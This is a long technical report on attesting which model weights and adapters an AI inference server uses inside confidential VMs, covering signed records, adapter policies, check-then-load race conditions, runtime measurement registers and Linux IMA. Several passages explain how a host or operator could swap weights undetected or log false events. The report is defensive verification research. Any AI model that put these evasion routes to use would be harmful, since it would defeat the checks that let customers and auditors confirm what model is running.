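A record can be genuine and still prove nothing about the weights. Guan (2026), in *AEX*, proposes signed records for existing AI services that link each request to its answer, and states plainly that they do not prove which weights the provider used. The proposal is still useful for answers that arrive in pieces. The server combines the hash of each piece with the hash of everything before it:

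c_i = H(c_(i−1), h_i)

where h_i is the hash of the i-th piece and its position. The starting value c_0 depends on the request. If someone removes, reorders or alters a piece, the final value no longer matches the one the server signed.

The adapter's hash has to come from the code that selects the matrices. A program that forwards requests to the server receives only the adapter's name, so a record it signed could identify the adapter only by name. The server could hash each adapter from the bytes it has loaded and store the hash next to the matrices. An in-place replacement would then have to update both together. According to vLLM, such replacements don't interrupt requests in progress, so one answer might involve two versions of an adapter. In that case, the record would need a hash for each range of tokens.

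Requesting a new hardware report for every answer would be slow, so Duddu and He attest a signing key once and use it to sign later records. They also combine many records in a hash tree, in which each pair of hashes produces a new hash until only one is left. A single attestation covers that last hash. With 1,024 requests in a tree, each user needs ten more hashes, or 320 bytes, to confirm that their record is included. If the server mixes a random value into each record before hashing it, users can't learn anything about other customers' requests from those hashes.

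### Three policies for adapters

An operator has to decide which adapters the measured software will accept. The table compares three policies for a service with 100 customised versions of the 140 GB model. It uses Anyscale's estimate that an adapter is typically less than 1% of the base model's size (here, less than 1.4 GB).

| Policy | Storage for 100 versions | To add a version | What a verifier can establish beforehand |
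| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No adapters | 14 TB | Build and approve a complete model | The server uses one approved model |
| Fixed approved list | At most 280 GB | Change the measured list and restart | The server uses the base model, alone or with a listed adapter |
| Any adapter, with a log | At most 280 GB | Load it and record its hash | The server will record each adapter it loads |

Verification is simplest if the operator bans loading adapters at run time and instead merges each one into a full copy of the model in advance, so that each copy has its own hash. The copies take up storage, but GPU memory is the larger problem. To keep all 100 versions ready, the operator needs enough memory for 100 complete models, while a shared server needs only enough for one base model and some adapters. Otherwise, the operator must load versions on demand and make customers wait. Li and colleagues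 use a variant of this policy in which each confidential VM has one approved adapter that users cannot switch off or replace. This saves storage, but each adapter still needs a separate VM with its own copy of the base model in memory.

With a fixed list, all 100 customers can share a server. The list takes up only 3.2 KB for 100 hashes of 32 bytes, plus a little more for the scales. Updates are the main drawback. If each customer revises its adapter once a week, the list changes about 14 times a day. Each change gives the server a new measurement, so the operator has to restart it and every verifier needs a new reference value. The operator could collect the changes and restart once a day, but a customer might then wait a day for an urgent correction. Someone also has to review each adapter before it goes on the list. Even then, the hospital can rule out an unknown adapter, but it needs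 a signed record for its request to rule out the bank's.

Logging has the lowest operating overhead of the policies. The server hashes an adapter only when loading it, which takes 0.7 seconds for a 1.4 GB adapter at 2 GB per second. Customers can update their adapters at any time without a restart. The log can grow quickly, though, if the server keeps discarding and reloading adapters. One load every ten seconds adds 8,640 entries a day. The operator also has to protect the log against later changes, for instance by extending a runtime measurement register with each entry.

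Logging leaves most of the work to the verifier. The hospital can recognise its own adapter's hash, but an inspector who finds a private adapter's hash can't tell from it what the adapter does. Logging also doesn't block unapproved adapters, so one could answer thousands of requests before anyone reads its log entry.

For a service where customers bring their own adapters, I would choose logging with signed records for each request, because each customer mainly needs to confirm that its own adapter was used. An inspector who must rule out all unapproved models needs the fixed list, and the operator has to accept the restarts.

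## Races between checking a model file and loading it

A list of approved adapters works only if the server loads the same bytes it checked, and the same is true for base weights. A program that reads a file twice, once to hash it and once to load it, can calculate the correct hash and still load something else. Security engineers call this a race condition because the outcome depends on whether the file changes between the two reads.

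### Hashing a file, then opening it again

The start script from the first section, which hashes the weights shortly before the server loads them, has this flaw. The sequence is as follows:

1. The script opens the file at a path such as /models/base.bin, reads it and calculates its hash.
2. It compares the result with the approved hash r and accepts the file.
3. It gives the path to the library that runs the model.
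4. The library opens the path again and reads whatever is there.

Between steps 1 and 4, a program inside the VM could move a different file to that path or overwrite the contents of the existing file. The script could guard against the first change by keeping the file open and having the library read from the open file, which remains the same file even if another one takes its path. A program could still overwrite the open file's contents.

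It would not stop the host either, because the host handles every read from the virtual disk. The host can return the approved bytes when the file is checked and altered bytes when it is loaded, without relying on lucky timing.

The Linux kernel sometimes hides the problem because it keeps recently read file data in memory. The library may therefore receive the bytes the script read, even if the host has since changed the disk. But the kernel discards this data when it needs the memory for something else, and then has to read the disk again. If the VM has much less than 140 GB of memory, the kernel has probably discarded the beginning of the file by the time the script reaches the end. A test with a small model could therefore reveal no problem on a server where a large model would be vulnerable.

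A scheduled download that installs a new version of the model at the same path could fall between the two reads by accident.

### Loading from the verified bytes

The remedy is to read the file only once. The program copies the file into memory, hashes that copy, and builds the model's tensors (the arrays of numbers that hold its weights) from the same copy. The path plays no further part. In the notation of the first section, loading then establishes two things:

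H(w_check) = r

w_use = w_check

The start script establishes only the first. The second holds from the moment of loading until something changes the weights in memory.

Li and colleagues built a loader of this kind for their private-adapter service. The loader first checks that the file names exactly match an approved list. It then reads each file into a byte object that the program cannot modify and checks the object's hash. It builds the tensors for OpenVINO, Intel's software for running models, from that same object. It then hashes the weights again as tensors to confirm that the conversion left them unchanged. The loader runs similar checks on the tokenizer's files.

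The private adapter arrives encrypted. The VM decrypts it in memory, using a method that fails if anyone has altered the encrypted file. It then builds the adapter's matrices without writing them to an ordinary file, so there is no second read that anyone could interfere with.

Keeping a full copy in memory is easy with a base model of 393 MiB, the size in this study. A loader for the 140 GB example could instead read each piece once, add it to a running hash and send it to the GPU. It could verify the file only after the last piece, so the server would have to refuse all requests until then. The loader would also be handling unverified data, which is dangerous with file formats that can run code. A separate approved hash for each piece avoids both problems, because the loader can reject a bad piece before using it.

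### Replacing the weights before and after the check

To measure the effect of the second read, Li and colleagues compared their loader with one that makes the same hash checks but then lets OpenVINO open the files by path. Both loaders ran the language model Qwen3-0.6B in a test environment where the path to the model was writable. The model always output its most likely next token, so the same weights and prompt should give the same answer every time. The experiment had 12 blocks, with 96 newly started processes and 1,080 answers in all.

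| Base weights | Loading from verified bytes | Loading by path |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Not replaced | Same answers as loading by path, in all 180 pairs | Same answers as verified bytes, in all 180 pairs |
| Replaced after the check | All 180 answers unchanged | All 180 answers changed |
| Replaced before the check | Rejected | Rejected (24 of 24 processes across both loaders) |

In the late replacement, the path loader accepted the approved hash and then ran a different model every time. Both loaders detected the wrong file in the early replacement, when it was in place before the check, so their hash checks worked equally well. The loaders' results in the late replacement therefore differ only because of the second read.

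The early rejections came before any client had sent a prompt, and the model produced no answers. But in this test, the adapter's owner had already sent the decryption key. An owner who releases a key after seeing an acceptable attestation report can't assume that the VM will then find the right base weights.

Li and colleagues timed the replacement to fall between the two reads, so the 180 changed answers show the effect of such a change but not how often an attacker would achieve that timing. A host that controls the disk should not find it difficult. The answers come from only 12 blocks, but more blocks would probably add little, since the result follows directly from how the two loaders read the file.

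### Files that cannot change

Li and colleagues ran a second comparison on a read-only image. This time the two loaders gave identical answers in all 144 pairs, and all 24 attempts by the service's user account to write to the model files failed. Loading by path was safe here because the path led to the same bytes when the file was checked and when it was loaded, so the race matters only where someone can change what the path leads to between those two steps.

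Whether the host can change the files after they are checked depends on where they are stored. In the study's fixed images, the read-only file system is part of the initial RAM disk. The boot process measures it, and the VM then holds it in encrypted memory, where the host can't alter it. Mounting a host-supplied disk as read-only blocks writes from inside the VM, but the host can still change the disk from outside. To protect such a disk from the host as well, the kernel has to check each block as it reads it, as dm-verity does.

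The write attempts also came from an account without administrator rights, so they do not show what an attacker who controlled the kernel could do. The kernel enforces the file system's read-only setting.

Loading from verified bytes may take slightly longer than loading by path. Over 12 separate VM starts, it took 1.08 times as long, with a 95% interval from 0.90 to 1.30, so the data are compatible with anything from a 10% decrease to a 30% increase in loading time. The service's median loading times were 6.2 seconds from verified bytes and 5.6 seconds by path. Once the model was running, average request times were almost identical for the two loaders, at 1.445 and 1.447 seconds.

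These timings come from a read-only image whose files the VM had already read during boot, so they may not carry over to a first read from a slow disk. Even so, verified-byte loading seems worth half a second on a server with read-only files. It would still protect the model if someone later moved the files to a writable disk, forgetting that they had been safe because they were read-only.

### A correct adapter that has no effect

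Even if a server loads exactly the bytes it checked, it may not use them. Li and colleagues tested this with an adapter trained to extract hotel and restaurant booking details from conversations. They ran the same 48 requests in three modes and repeated the whole set three times:

- In the enabled mode, the server applied the adapter with a scale of 2.
- In the disabled mode, it ran the base model without an adapter.
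- In the zero-scale mode, it loaded the real adapter but multiplied its contribution by zero.

The enabled answers differed from the disabled answers in all 144 pairs, and from the zero-scale answers in all 144 pairs. The disabled and zero-scale answers were identical in every pair. A server in zero-scale mode therefore behaves exactly as if it had no adapter, even though it has loaded one with the correct hash.

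The difference can be large. On 400 conversations, Qwen3-0.6B with the adapter extracted every detail correctly 62% of the time on a GPU. Without the adapter, but with three worked examples in each prompt, it did so 14.25% of the time. A customer who relied on the adapter's hash alone would have no warning of such a drop.

The loader also checks the adapter's structure. The adapter has 392 matrices, two for each of seven parts in each of the model's 28 layers, and the loader compares their names, shapes, number formats, rank and scale with the approved description. This guards against matrices that the server could load but would put in the wrong places. The loader rejected all 36 altered versions that Li and colleagues gave it.

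A remote client can't see directly whether the adapter is on, so it has to infer this from the measured code. The service's fixed image has no command that disables the adapter or sets its scale to zero, and the research images that offer these modes have different measurements. A client that accepts only the fixed image can therefore conclude that the adapter is on, as long as the code works as written.

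### A small model on an outdated platform

The hash check runs inside the VM, so a remote client relies on the measurements to know that the loader performs it. In one test, Li and colleagues modified the loader but let it keep reporting its old name. In another, they changed the boot parameters. The measurements revealed both changes, and neither the client nor the adapter's owner sent any secrets. Three normal starts of the approved image passed.

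Intel gives each machine a security status that depends on whether its firmware and other protected components have the latest fixes. The cloud machine in the study had the status "OutOfDate". Li and colleagues wrote a strict policy that requires an up-to-date status and tested it on six attestation reports. It rejected all six. For the rest of the work they used a policy that explicitly accepts the outdated status.

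This weakens the study's evidence about isolation more than its evidence about the race, which depends on how a program reads files and would also occur on a fully patched machine. The scale of the experiment is a bigger limitation for model serving. The model was more than 100 times smaller than the 70-billion-parameter example, in a 4-bit format, and ran on eight virtual processors of one cloud service. Because it ran entirely on the CPU, its weights stayed in the VM's own memory. A GPU server has to copy the weights again, and may divide them among several GPUs or convert them to another format. The study did not test whether the weights are still correct after those steps.

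### Data in protected memory

Duddu and He apply the single-read idea to data as well as models, in a system that accepts private data from several parties. They write that hashing each party's input "introduces no time-of-check-to-time-of-use gap", because the hash covers the copy in the VM's protected memory. If the data are too large for memory, the system checks them each time it reads them.

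For large data, they follow *PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026), which Duddu also worked on. PAL\*M is a framework for proving facts about a model's history, such as which dataset a developer used to train it. Its implementation runs on Intel TDX with an NVIDIA H100 GPU.

If the dataset fits in memory, the framework loads all of it, hashes it once and uses that copy throughout. Hashing adds very little time. Training GPT-2, a small language model, on a collection of books took 401.65 minutes with hashing and 401.60 without.

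Datasets for language models are often too large to hold in memory, so programs use memory mapping. The program treats the file as if it were in memory, and the operating system fetches each part from disk when the program needs it. Because most of the file stays on disk, the host can change a record after the program has hashed the file but before training uses that record.

Chantasantitam and colleagues therefore hash each record when the program reads it. Training usually takes records in random order, which rules out an ordinary hash of the whole sequence, since every order would give a different result. They use a multiset hash instead, which turns each record into a large number and multiplies the numbers together:

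MSH = h(d_1, 1) × h(d_2, 2) × … × h(d_n, n) mod q

Here d_i is the i-th record, h is a function that converts a record and its position into a number, and q is a 2,048-bit prime. Multiplication gives the same product in any order, so the verifier can calculate the expected value in advance.

Including each record's position in h prevents the host from swapping records. If the program asks for record 7 and the host returns record 12, the program multiplies by h(d_12, 7), which is not a factor of the approved product, so the final value no longer matches. Without the positions, the host could change the order of the records without changing the product, and the order in which the model sees records can affect the resulting model.

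Hashing each record takes about 2.3 to 2.6 milliseconds. The effect on the total time depends on how much other work the program does with the record. Hashing increased the time to train GPT-2 from 401 to 425 minutes. It increased the time to calculate statistics about the same collection, which needs far less work per record, from 332 to 577 minutes.

The method works only if the program reads every record exactly once. For programs that need only part of the data, Chantasantitam and colleagues suggest a hash tree, which requires more hashes per record but can check any record separately.

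### Whether hashing at each access closes the gap

With a multiset hash, the verifier detects an altered record only at the end, after the program has used it. This is acceptable for training, because the verifier can reject the finished model. But a person asking a chatbot for advice might already have acted on the answer. With a hash tree, the program can check each record before using it, as Duddu and He's approach requires for data outside memory.

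The claim that no gap remains is also true only if the program uses the exact bytes it hashed. Memory mapping makes this hard to guarantee because, when memory runs short, the kernel can drop a mapped part of a file and read it from disk again at the next use. The host may then supply different bytes at the same address. A program that hashes a record through the mapping and then reads it through the mapping again therefore has the same race as the path loader. To avoid it, the program has to copy the record into its own memory, then hash and use that copy.

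Chantasantitam and colleagues verified their protocol with Tamarin, software that searches a formal description of a protocol for possible attacks. In their description of memory-mapped data, each batch arrives once from the untrusted disk, and the same batch goes into both the computation and the hash. The proof therefore assumes that the program reads the data only once. It supports the design, but someone would still have to confirm that the Python code and its underlying libraries meet this assumption.

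Duddu and He's claim applies to the parties' inputs, not the model's weights, which their system hashes only at startup. Hashing the weights for every answer would be impractical. For the 8-billion-parameter model Ministral-8B, it would make the service about 30 times slower, since the hash took 58.4 seconds and an answer took 1.9 seconds.

PAL\*M also includes hashes of the weights in its evidence, but assumes that the weights fit in GPU memory. Chantasantitam and colleagues suggest that the multiset hash could cover weights that stay on disk, though they did not test this. Inference would often break the hash's requirement that data be read exactly once, because a server reuses its weights for every token and a mixture-of-experts model uses only some of them each time. A hash tree would suit such a server better, but the extra disk reads alone could make inference very slow.

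Their measurements also suggest that the start script's race lasts longer than estimated in the first section. Hashing the roughly 15 GB of Llama-3.1-8B took about 27 seconds, a rate of 0.55 GB per second. At that rate, hashing 140 GB once would take more than four minutes instead of 70 seconds. A faster implementation would shorten the race, but a loader that reads the file only once avoids it at any hashing speed.

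### Changes after loading

Protected memory does not stop software inside the VM from changing the weights after loading. If Duddu and He's system ran on an inference server that accepts weight updates, the operator could replace the model after startup. The system would keep signing records with the hash of the old weights unless someone changed it to rehash the weights after each update.

More frequent hashing would shorten this period but add processing time. PAL\*M can produce evidence for a single answer or for a whole conversation. With Llama-3.1-8B, producing evidence raised the total time from 14.5 to 43.3 seconds for one answer and from 227 to 256 seconds for a session of 50 prompts. The hashing took about the same time in both cases, which indicates that the framework hashes the weights once per session. If software inside the VM swapped the weights after the hash, the remaining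 answers would come from a model that the evidence does not cover.

Li and colleagues deal with this period by restricting what the software can do. Once the model is ready, their service refuses any second key delivery that would overwrite it. The service runs without administrator rights, and the image restricts process tracing (which lets one program inspect or alter another's memory), loading kernel modules and replacing the kernel. It also turns off interactive consoles and the cloud provider's management software. With these restrictions, no ordinary command can change the weights, but a bug in the service or the kernel could still allow it. The replacement tests covered files on disk, not weights already in memory.

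## Runtime measurement registers and their event logs

The launch measurement is complete before a server reads any weights, so it cannot reflect a model or adapter that the server loads later. A runtime measurement register can reflect these later loads because software inside the confidential VM adds a hash to it whenever something relevant happens. The next attestation report contains the register's new value. Because the register holds only one short value, the software also keeps an event log of the events that produced it.

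### The extend operation

Software can change the register in only one way, by extending it:

R_new = H(R_old || digest)

Here R_old is the register's current value, digest is the hash of the new event, and || joins two byte strings end to end. On Intel TDX, H is the hash function SHA-384, and the register and digest are each 48 bytes.

Each new value depends on the one before it, so the final value depends on every event and on their order. For two different events a and b, starting from R0:

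H(H(R0 || a) || b) ≠ H(H(R0 || b) || a)

The order of events matters on a model server. Loading an adapter and then unloading it leaves the base model running alone, while unloading it and then loading it leaves the adapter active.

To make two different logs produce the same value, an attacker would have to find two inputs with the same SHA-384 hash, which is infeasible. To erase an event, the attacker would need a digest d for which H(R_now || d) equals the value from before the event, and finding one is also infeasible. The register returns to its starting value only when the VM restarts.

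### Replaying a log

Suppose the server in the 70-billion-parameter example uses one register, which starts as 48 zero bytes (R0). The server records three events.

| Event | Digest | Register afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Load the base model | e1 = H("load base", H(base)) | R1 = H(R0 \|\| e1) |
| Load adapter A with a scale of 2 | e2 = H("load adapter", H(A), 2) | R2 = H(R1 \|\| e2) |
| Unload adapter A | e3 = H("unload adapter", H(A)) | R3 = H(R2 \|\| e3) |

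A verifier sends a nonce and receives a report and the log. It then replays the log:

1. It checks the report's signature and nonce, and reads the register's value from the report.
2. It recalculates e1, e2 and e3 from the descriptions in the log.
3. It starts from 48 zero bytes and extends that value with each digest in turn.
4. It compares the result with the register's value.
5. If the two match, it works out which model the server should now be using. In this case, it is the base model alone.

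The log does not need a signature or protected storage. If the operator deletes the last two entries to hide the adapter, the replay ends at R1, which does not match the R3 that the hardware signed. In its test on Google Cloud, CENSUS took the expected register values from the event log of a virtual TPM (a software version of a security chip), so an altered log would not have matched Intel's signed quote.

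The verifier recalculates the digests because the register covers only the digests, not the descriptions. If e3 were just the hash of the adapter's files, the operator could change "unload" to "load" in the log and the replay would still succeed. Each digest must therefore cover the whole event record.

A fresh nonce is more useful for a runtime register than for the launch measurement, which never changes. It shows that the report includes every entry up to the moment of signing. Without it, the operator could send an old report that contains R1 with a log that contains only e1, and the two would match. If the server records an event between producing the report and copying the log, the log may contain entries that the report doesn't cover. The verifier can then check that the first part of the log reproduces the register, and request another report for the rest.

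Replaying a log takes little computation, but logs can become long. For a server that loads an adapter every ten seconds, the digests alone take up about 415 KB a day, or 12 MB a month. A client that connects for the first time after a month needs all of them, because the replay has to start from zero. A client that saves the last value it verified can request only the later entries when it returns.

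### Registers on Intel, AMD and Arm hardware

Intel (2025) specifies one build-time register and four runtime registers for each TDX virtual machine. The TDX module, Intel's software layer that manages these machines, calculates the build-time register, MRTD, when the host finishes building the VM. After that, software in the VM can extend the runtime registers, RTMR0 to RTMR3. A report contains all five. By convention, they have the following roles:

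| Register | Usual contents |
| --- | --- |
| MRTD | The firmware |
| RTMR0 | The virtual hardware's configuration and the firmware's settings |
| RTMR1 | The boot loader or kernel |
| RTMR2 | The kernel command line and initial RAM disk, if they are separate from the kernel |
| RTMR3 | Events from software that starts later |

The registers' contents vary with how the VM boots. In the single-file boot that CENSUS tested, RTMR2 stayed at zero. CENSUS did not calculate RTMR0 in advance, because that register's contents vary more and are harder to reproduce. A model server would normally use RTMR3, so that loading an adapter does not change the values that identify the operating system.

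AMD SEV-SNP has no register that software can extend after launch, but a virtual TPM can provide registers that work by the same extend operation. AMD divides the software in a confidential VM into privilege levels, and a program at the most privileged one, VMPL 0, can keep memory that the VM's own kernel cannot change. *Attestable Audit* (Imamura, 2026) describes a virtual TPM at this level, isolated from both the kernel and the hypervisor. The TPM can put a hash of its public key in the report data of an AMD attestation report. Because the report also shows which privilege level requested it, the kernel cannot pass off its own key as the TPM's.

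Many virtual TPMs do not meet this standard. *Full Trust Alchemist* (Galanou, Lubitz et al., 2025) reports that they typically run outside the confidential VM, under the control of the hypervisor or the system firmware. A host that controls the TPM could reset its registers or report false values. Moving the TPM into the VM solves this, but the paper notes that it requires firmware and kernel changes that standard cloud services may not support.

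Arm's Confidential Compute Architecture is closer to Intel's design. A realm, Arm's name for a confidential VM, has an initial measurement and extensible measurements that software can add to after launch. Galanou and colleagues note that a realm's signed token contains its measurements and a challenge from the verifier, which serves as a nonce.

Linux gives programs a common interface to such registers, which Xing (2025) proposed in *tsm-mr* and applied to TDX. According to the Linux kernel documentation (2025), Linux 6.16 presents each TDX register as a file. Reading the file returns the register's value. Writing 48 bytes to a runtime register's file extends the register, and a shorter write fails. MRTD's file is read-only.

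The Linux kernel documentation's *Measurement Registers* requires a driver for another platform to declare each register's name, size and hash function, and whether programs can read or write it. A write usually extends the register, but its effect can vary with the platform, so a program that runs on several platforms has to check what a write does on each one. The interface accepts only the digest, so the program has to store the event's description in its own log.

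### Events that never reach the register

The hardware extends a register only when software inside the VM requests it. It accepts any digest of the right length and does not observe what the VM loads.

Suppose the server from the worked example records every model it loads. An operator with console access then starts a second inference process that records nothing, loads different weights into it and directs users' requests there. The register stays at R3, the log still replays correctly, and nothing in the report reveals the second model. The verifier therefore concludes that the base model is running alone.

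Software can also record events that did not happen. The server could extend the register with e3 and leave adapter A in memory, or record the approved hash of a base model and then load a different one. Nobody can remove an entry afterwards, but its accuracy depends on the code that recorded it.

On Intel TDX modules that support sealing keys, a VM can derive an encryption key from chosen runtime registers, and a VM with different values in those registers gets a different key. Intel designed this so that only a VM in a compatible state can decrypt stored data. A server that records an unapproved model in one of these registers loses access to the key, but if it loads the same model without recording it, the key still works because the register does not change.

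### Measuring before use

A verifier can rely on a log if approved code was in control before each event. The boot process achieves this by having each program hash the next one, extend a register with the result, and only then start it.

Suppose an attacker replaces the inference server with a version that records nothing. The start program hashes the altered server and extends the register with that hash before running it. The altered server can omit its later actions from the log, but it cannot remove its own hash from the register, so a verifier will see that an unknown server started. If the start program ran the server before recording it, the altered server could block the recording or restore the original file before it was hashed.

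This gives the verifier a simple rule for reading a log. It should go through the entries in order and stop trusting them at the first program it does not recognise. For example:

1. approved kernel
2. approved inference server
3. unknown debugging tool, run with administrator rights
4. approved base model

The fourth entry is weak evidence that the server loaded the approved model. The debugging tool could have made that entry itself, or changed the server to load a different model and record the approved hash.

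The server should likewise hash the weights, extend the register with the hash, and only then start answering requests. If the extend fails, it should refuse to answer. It also has to load the exact bytes it hashed, or the register could keep a misleading entry until the VM restarts.

Measuring before use does not protect against a bug in approved code. An attacker who takes over the inference server through a flaw like those CERT/CC reported in SGLang does not have to start a new program, so the chain has nothing to measure. Linux's Integrity Measurement Architecture (IMA) can do some of the measuring in place of the server by hashing files automatically as programs open them. But weights that arrive directly from another machine's GPUs do not pass through a file, so IMA would not record them.

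### History and present state

A register reflects what has happened since the VM started, and the verifier has to work out the present state from that history. Suppose the server crashes with adapter A loaded, and a new server process starts in the same VM without it. The log contains no unload event, so the verifier would conclude that A is still active. The start program could record each new server process, and the verifier could treat that entry as clearing all adapters. But SGLang's weight cache keeps the base weights in GPU memory when the server restarts, so the verifier can't assume that a new process has loaded new weights. It therefore needs to know which earlier events each new event cancels on the particular server.

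Old entries also stay in the register after they stop being relevant. If an operator loads an unapproved model by mistake and restores the approved one five minutes later, every report will reflect the mistake until the VM restarts. This helps an auditor who wants to know whether the operator ever used another model. But a customer who only wants to know which model is answering now has to replay the log each time, because the register has no single correct value. A restart clears the register, so the auditor has to collect a report and a log before each restart.

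Intel's TDX module can be updated while VMs are running, so a report contains the module's security version both when the VM was created and when the report was generated. The current version is available because the module is part of the platform that produces the report. The platform does not track model weights in this way, so software in the VM would have to supply their current hash.

A report also cannot include later events. If the server loads an adapter at t3, the register changes, but the report the user accepted at t1 does not. Repeated attestation shortens the time before the user finds out about the change.

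Alternatively, the measured server could close every connection and create a new key whenever it extends the register, so clients would have to request a new report before sending another prompt. This would suit a server that changes models once a month, but if the server loads an adapter every ten seconds, its clients would spend much of their time reconnecting.

### Recording workloads from the kernel

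If the kernel records events, an application cannot avoid the log simply by leaving out the extend call. Galanou and colleagues built such a system for AMD SEV-SNP machines that several customers share. Customers' containers (packages of an application and the files it needs) and many security settings arrive after boot, so the launch measurement does not cover them.

The system works as follows:

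1. At boot, a script in the initial RAM disk checks the root file system against a hash in the kernel command line. The launch measurement covers both the script and the hash.
2. A recorder hashes container images, deployment files and settings as customers add them.
3. Small programs in the kernel record chosen events while the VM runs. They use eBPF, a Linux feature for adding checked code to a running kernel. Other eBPF programs stop outside processes from changing the log or loading eBPF code of their own.
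4. A reporter creates a key pair at startup and puts the public key in an AMD report. When a verifier asks about a workload, the reporter gathers the relevant records, signs them together with the verifier's nonce, and puts a hash of the evidence in the report data of a new AMD report.

In one of the paper's two use cases, the system records how a company builds its software. An eBPF program inspects every command that starts and, if the command fetches source code with git, logs the repository's address and the exact version. This logging does not depend on the build script. But an eBPF program records only the kinds of events its developer anticipated. For example, one that logs only model files would miss weights that a training program sends straight to the GPU.

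The design protects its log with the kernel's access rules instead of a runtime register, so an attacker who took over the kernel could leave out new entries and also rewrite old ones. A register would protect the old entries.

Galanou and colleagues trust the processor and AMD's security coprocessor, and treat the cloud provider, its other customers and the VM's administrators as possible attackers. They also trust the software that deploys the containers, reasoning that the kernel protects it. They exclude side channels, denial of service, and attacks that restore an old copy of saved data.

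The measured overhead is low. On a 16-core AMD server, the boot check took 2.63 seconds for a root file system of 2,641 MB. A report on one workload took about 12 milliseconds, including 5.3 milliseconds for the hardware to produce the AMD report. The guards on the log added no noticeable delay to opening files. By contrast, recording file access across the whole system with IMA slowed large software builds by up to 62% when 64 of them ran at once.

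These figures are of little use for predicting a model server's performance, because the workload in the 12-millisecond test had only 12 files totaling 92 KB. Model weights of 140 GB are about 1.5 million times as large. At the boot check's speed of about 1 GB per second, hashing them would take about 140 seconds for each report. Galanou and colleagues leave machine-learning workloads to future work.

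When a verifier asks for a new measurement of a workload's files, the recorder hashes the files on disk at that moment, and those files may differ from the model in memory.

### Pod identities in the report data

Some designers deliberately keep short-lived workloads out of the registers. *Implement Kubernetes Pod-Level Remote Attestation for Confidential Workloads on dstack* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes dstack-capsule, a system for Kubernetes, which runs software across many machines in groups of containers called pods. Dstack-capsule runs many pods in one Intel TDX virtual machine and gives each pod its own attestation reports. The paper's authors work at the phone maker OPPO and at Phala, which develops dstack.

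Yang and colleagues considered extending RTMR3 with a hash of each pod, but chose to divide the evidence in two instead. Pods start and stop constantly, so the register would keep changing, a verifier would need the complete history of pods on the machine, and the log would grow without limit.

RTMR3 covers the platform. When the VM starts, a program called the agent extends the register with its own configuration and public key, among other values. Kubernetes then starts the system's privileged components, such as the storage and network services. Once they are running, the cluster's controller triggers what Yang and colleagues call a privilege fuse. The agent sets a flag and writes a marker file. From then on, it rejects every new pod that asks for special privileges and no longer extends RTMR3.

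The report data covers the pod. A pod requests a report through a local connection to the agent, which asks the kernel which process is at the other end, so that one pod cannot claim another's identity. The agent then fills the report data with

SHA-256(user data, pod ID, hash of the pod's specification, workload ID)

and requests a quote. The specification lists the pod's container images, commands, environment variables and storage volumes. A verifier checks the quote's signature, the values for the operating system, the replay of RTMR3, and the pod's hash.

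The freeze of RTMR3 appears to be a rule in the agent's code, since Yang and colleagues do not describe a hardware lock and Intel's specification lets the VM extend its runtime registers. Verifiers would still reject the machine if other software extended RTMR3 after the fuse, because the value would no longer match. More importantly, the freeze means that RTMR3 does not record which pods have run, so a verifier has to trust the agent to identify the current one.

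A model server's pod specification includes environment variables, so a verifier could check that it doesn't set the ones that enable vLLM's weight updates or run-time adapters. But if the specification gives only a folder or a download address for the weights, the specification's hash does not cover the weights' contents. The server could hash the weights itself and pass the result to the agent as user data. The signed report would then link the weights' hash to the pod that supplied it.

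Yang and colleagues assume that the cloud operator and the pod's developer may both be malicious and may collude. They trust Intel's hardware and microcode, the open-source operating system image, and a key server in a separate trusted execution environment. They do not consider side channels or flaws in applications' own protocols.

An attestation took about 24 milliseconds on average over 20 runs, with 17 spent in the agent and 7 in the hardware. The shared system used 793 MB of memory, plus about 2 MB for each idle pod. Confidential Containers, an existing project that gives each pod its own VM, used about 2,075 MB per pod. RTMR3 did not change when Yang and colleagues started 20 pods after the fuse, and the agent ignored an attempt to forge a pod's identity.

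It is unclear which hardware produced the timings, because the paper lists the processors as Ice Lake, a generation that Intel released before TDX. The memory tests used idle containers, and GPU support is still future work.

### A server that hashes its own weights

Imamura applies attestation to model weights directly. A company that keeps its weights secret can publish their hash, but a verifier who has never seen the weights learns nothing about the model from it. Imamura proposes to link the hash to test results in three steps:

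1. The company runs a test inside an attested VM with a GPU, for example of how well the model resists prompt injection (instructions hidden in its input). The test program hashes the weights and puts H(H(weights), test settings, scores) in its report data.
2. An open-source inference server loads the weights in another confidential VM, hashes them, and adds the hash to its own evidence.
3. The verifier checks both reports and confirms that they contain the same hash of the weights.

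The verifier then knows how the running model scored, although the company never disclosed the weights. The company can reuse one set of test results for every server that runs the same model.

The verifier has to trust the hardware, the test program and the inference server, whose code it can inspect, but it does not have to trust the company. Imamura explains that the verifier believes the reported hash because it has checked the code that calculates it. A company could still run many tests and present only the best results, so Imamura recommends that verifiers specify in advance which tests they require.

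The server could put a hash of the model weights in the report data, a runtime register or an IMA log. The report data can hold the current hash, but the server fills it in anew for each report, so it contains no history. A register keeps a permanent record of every model the server has logged, but the verifier needs its event log to interpret it. Using both the report data and a register would give the verifier the current hash and a history to check it against. Neither would reveal a weight swap by an attacker who had taken over the server, because the attacker could keep reporting the old hash and not update the register.

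No one has measured the overhead of this design. Imamura's prototype runs a security scanner on Python code inside Intel SGX, an older technology that isolates a single program, and does not include an inference server or a language model. At the hashing speeds in the earlier examples, hashing a 140 GB model would add one to four minutes each time the server loaded it.

The proposal also does not specify what happens after loading. The server would have to report every weight update and adapter before answering another request, because the test scores apply only to the model the company tested.

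## Linux file measurement and the races it records

A server that records its own model loads can omit one. The Integrity Measurement Architecture (IMA) moves the recording into the Linux kernel, which hashes files as programs open them. *PDRIMA* (2025), a design for similar measurements on Arm processors, divides IMA's work into four functions: collecting hashes, storing them in a protected list, appraising files against trusted values, and attesting the list to a remote verifier. An operator who only needs a record of the files can leave appraisal off.

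### From opening a file to an entry in the list

Suppose the inference server in the 70-billion-parameter example opens the file /models/base.bin. Sailer, Hallyn and colleagues, in *ima_main.c*, the kernel source file that controls IMA, set out what happens next:

1. The kernel compares the request with its policy, a set of rules that select files. If no rule matches, the server gets the file and the list stays as it was.
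2. It checks whether another program has the file open in a way that conflicts with the request.
3. If it has measured the file before and has detected no change since, it lets the server have the file without a new entry.
4. Otherwise, it reads the whole file and calculates its hash.
5. It appends an entry to the list and extends a register with the entry's hash.
6. The server receives the open file.

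Imamura explains that in a confidential VM, the register is either part of a virtual TPM inside the VM or one of Intel TDX's runtime registers. At 2 GB per second, the server waits 70 seconds at step 4 before it can read the first byte.

The new entry looks like this, with invented and shortened hashes:

`10 3e7a[..] ima-ng sha256:91c4[..] /models/base.bin`

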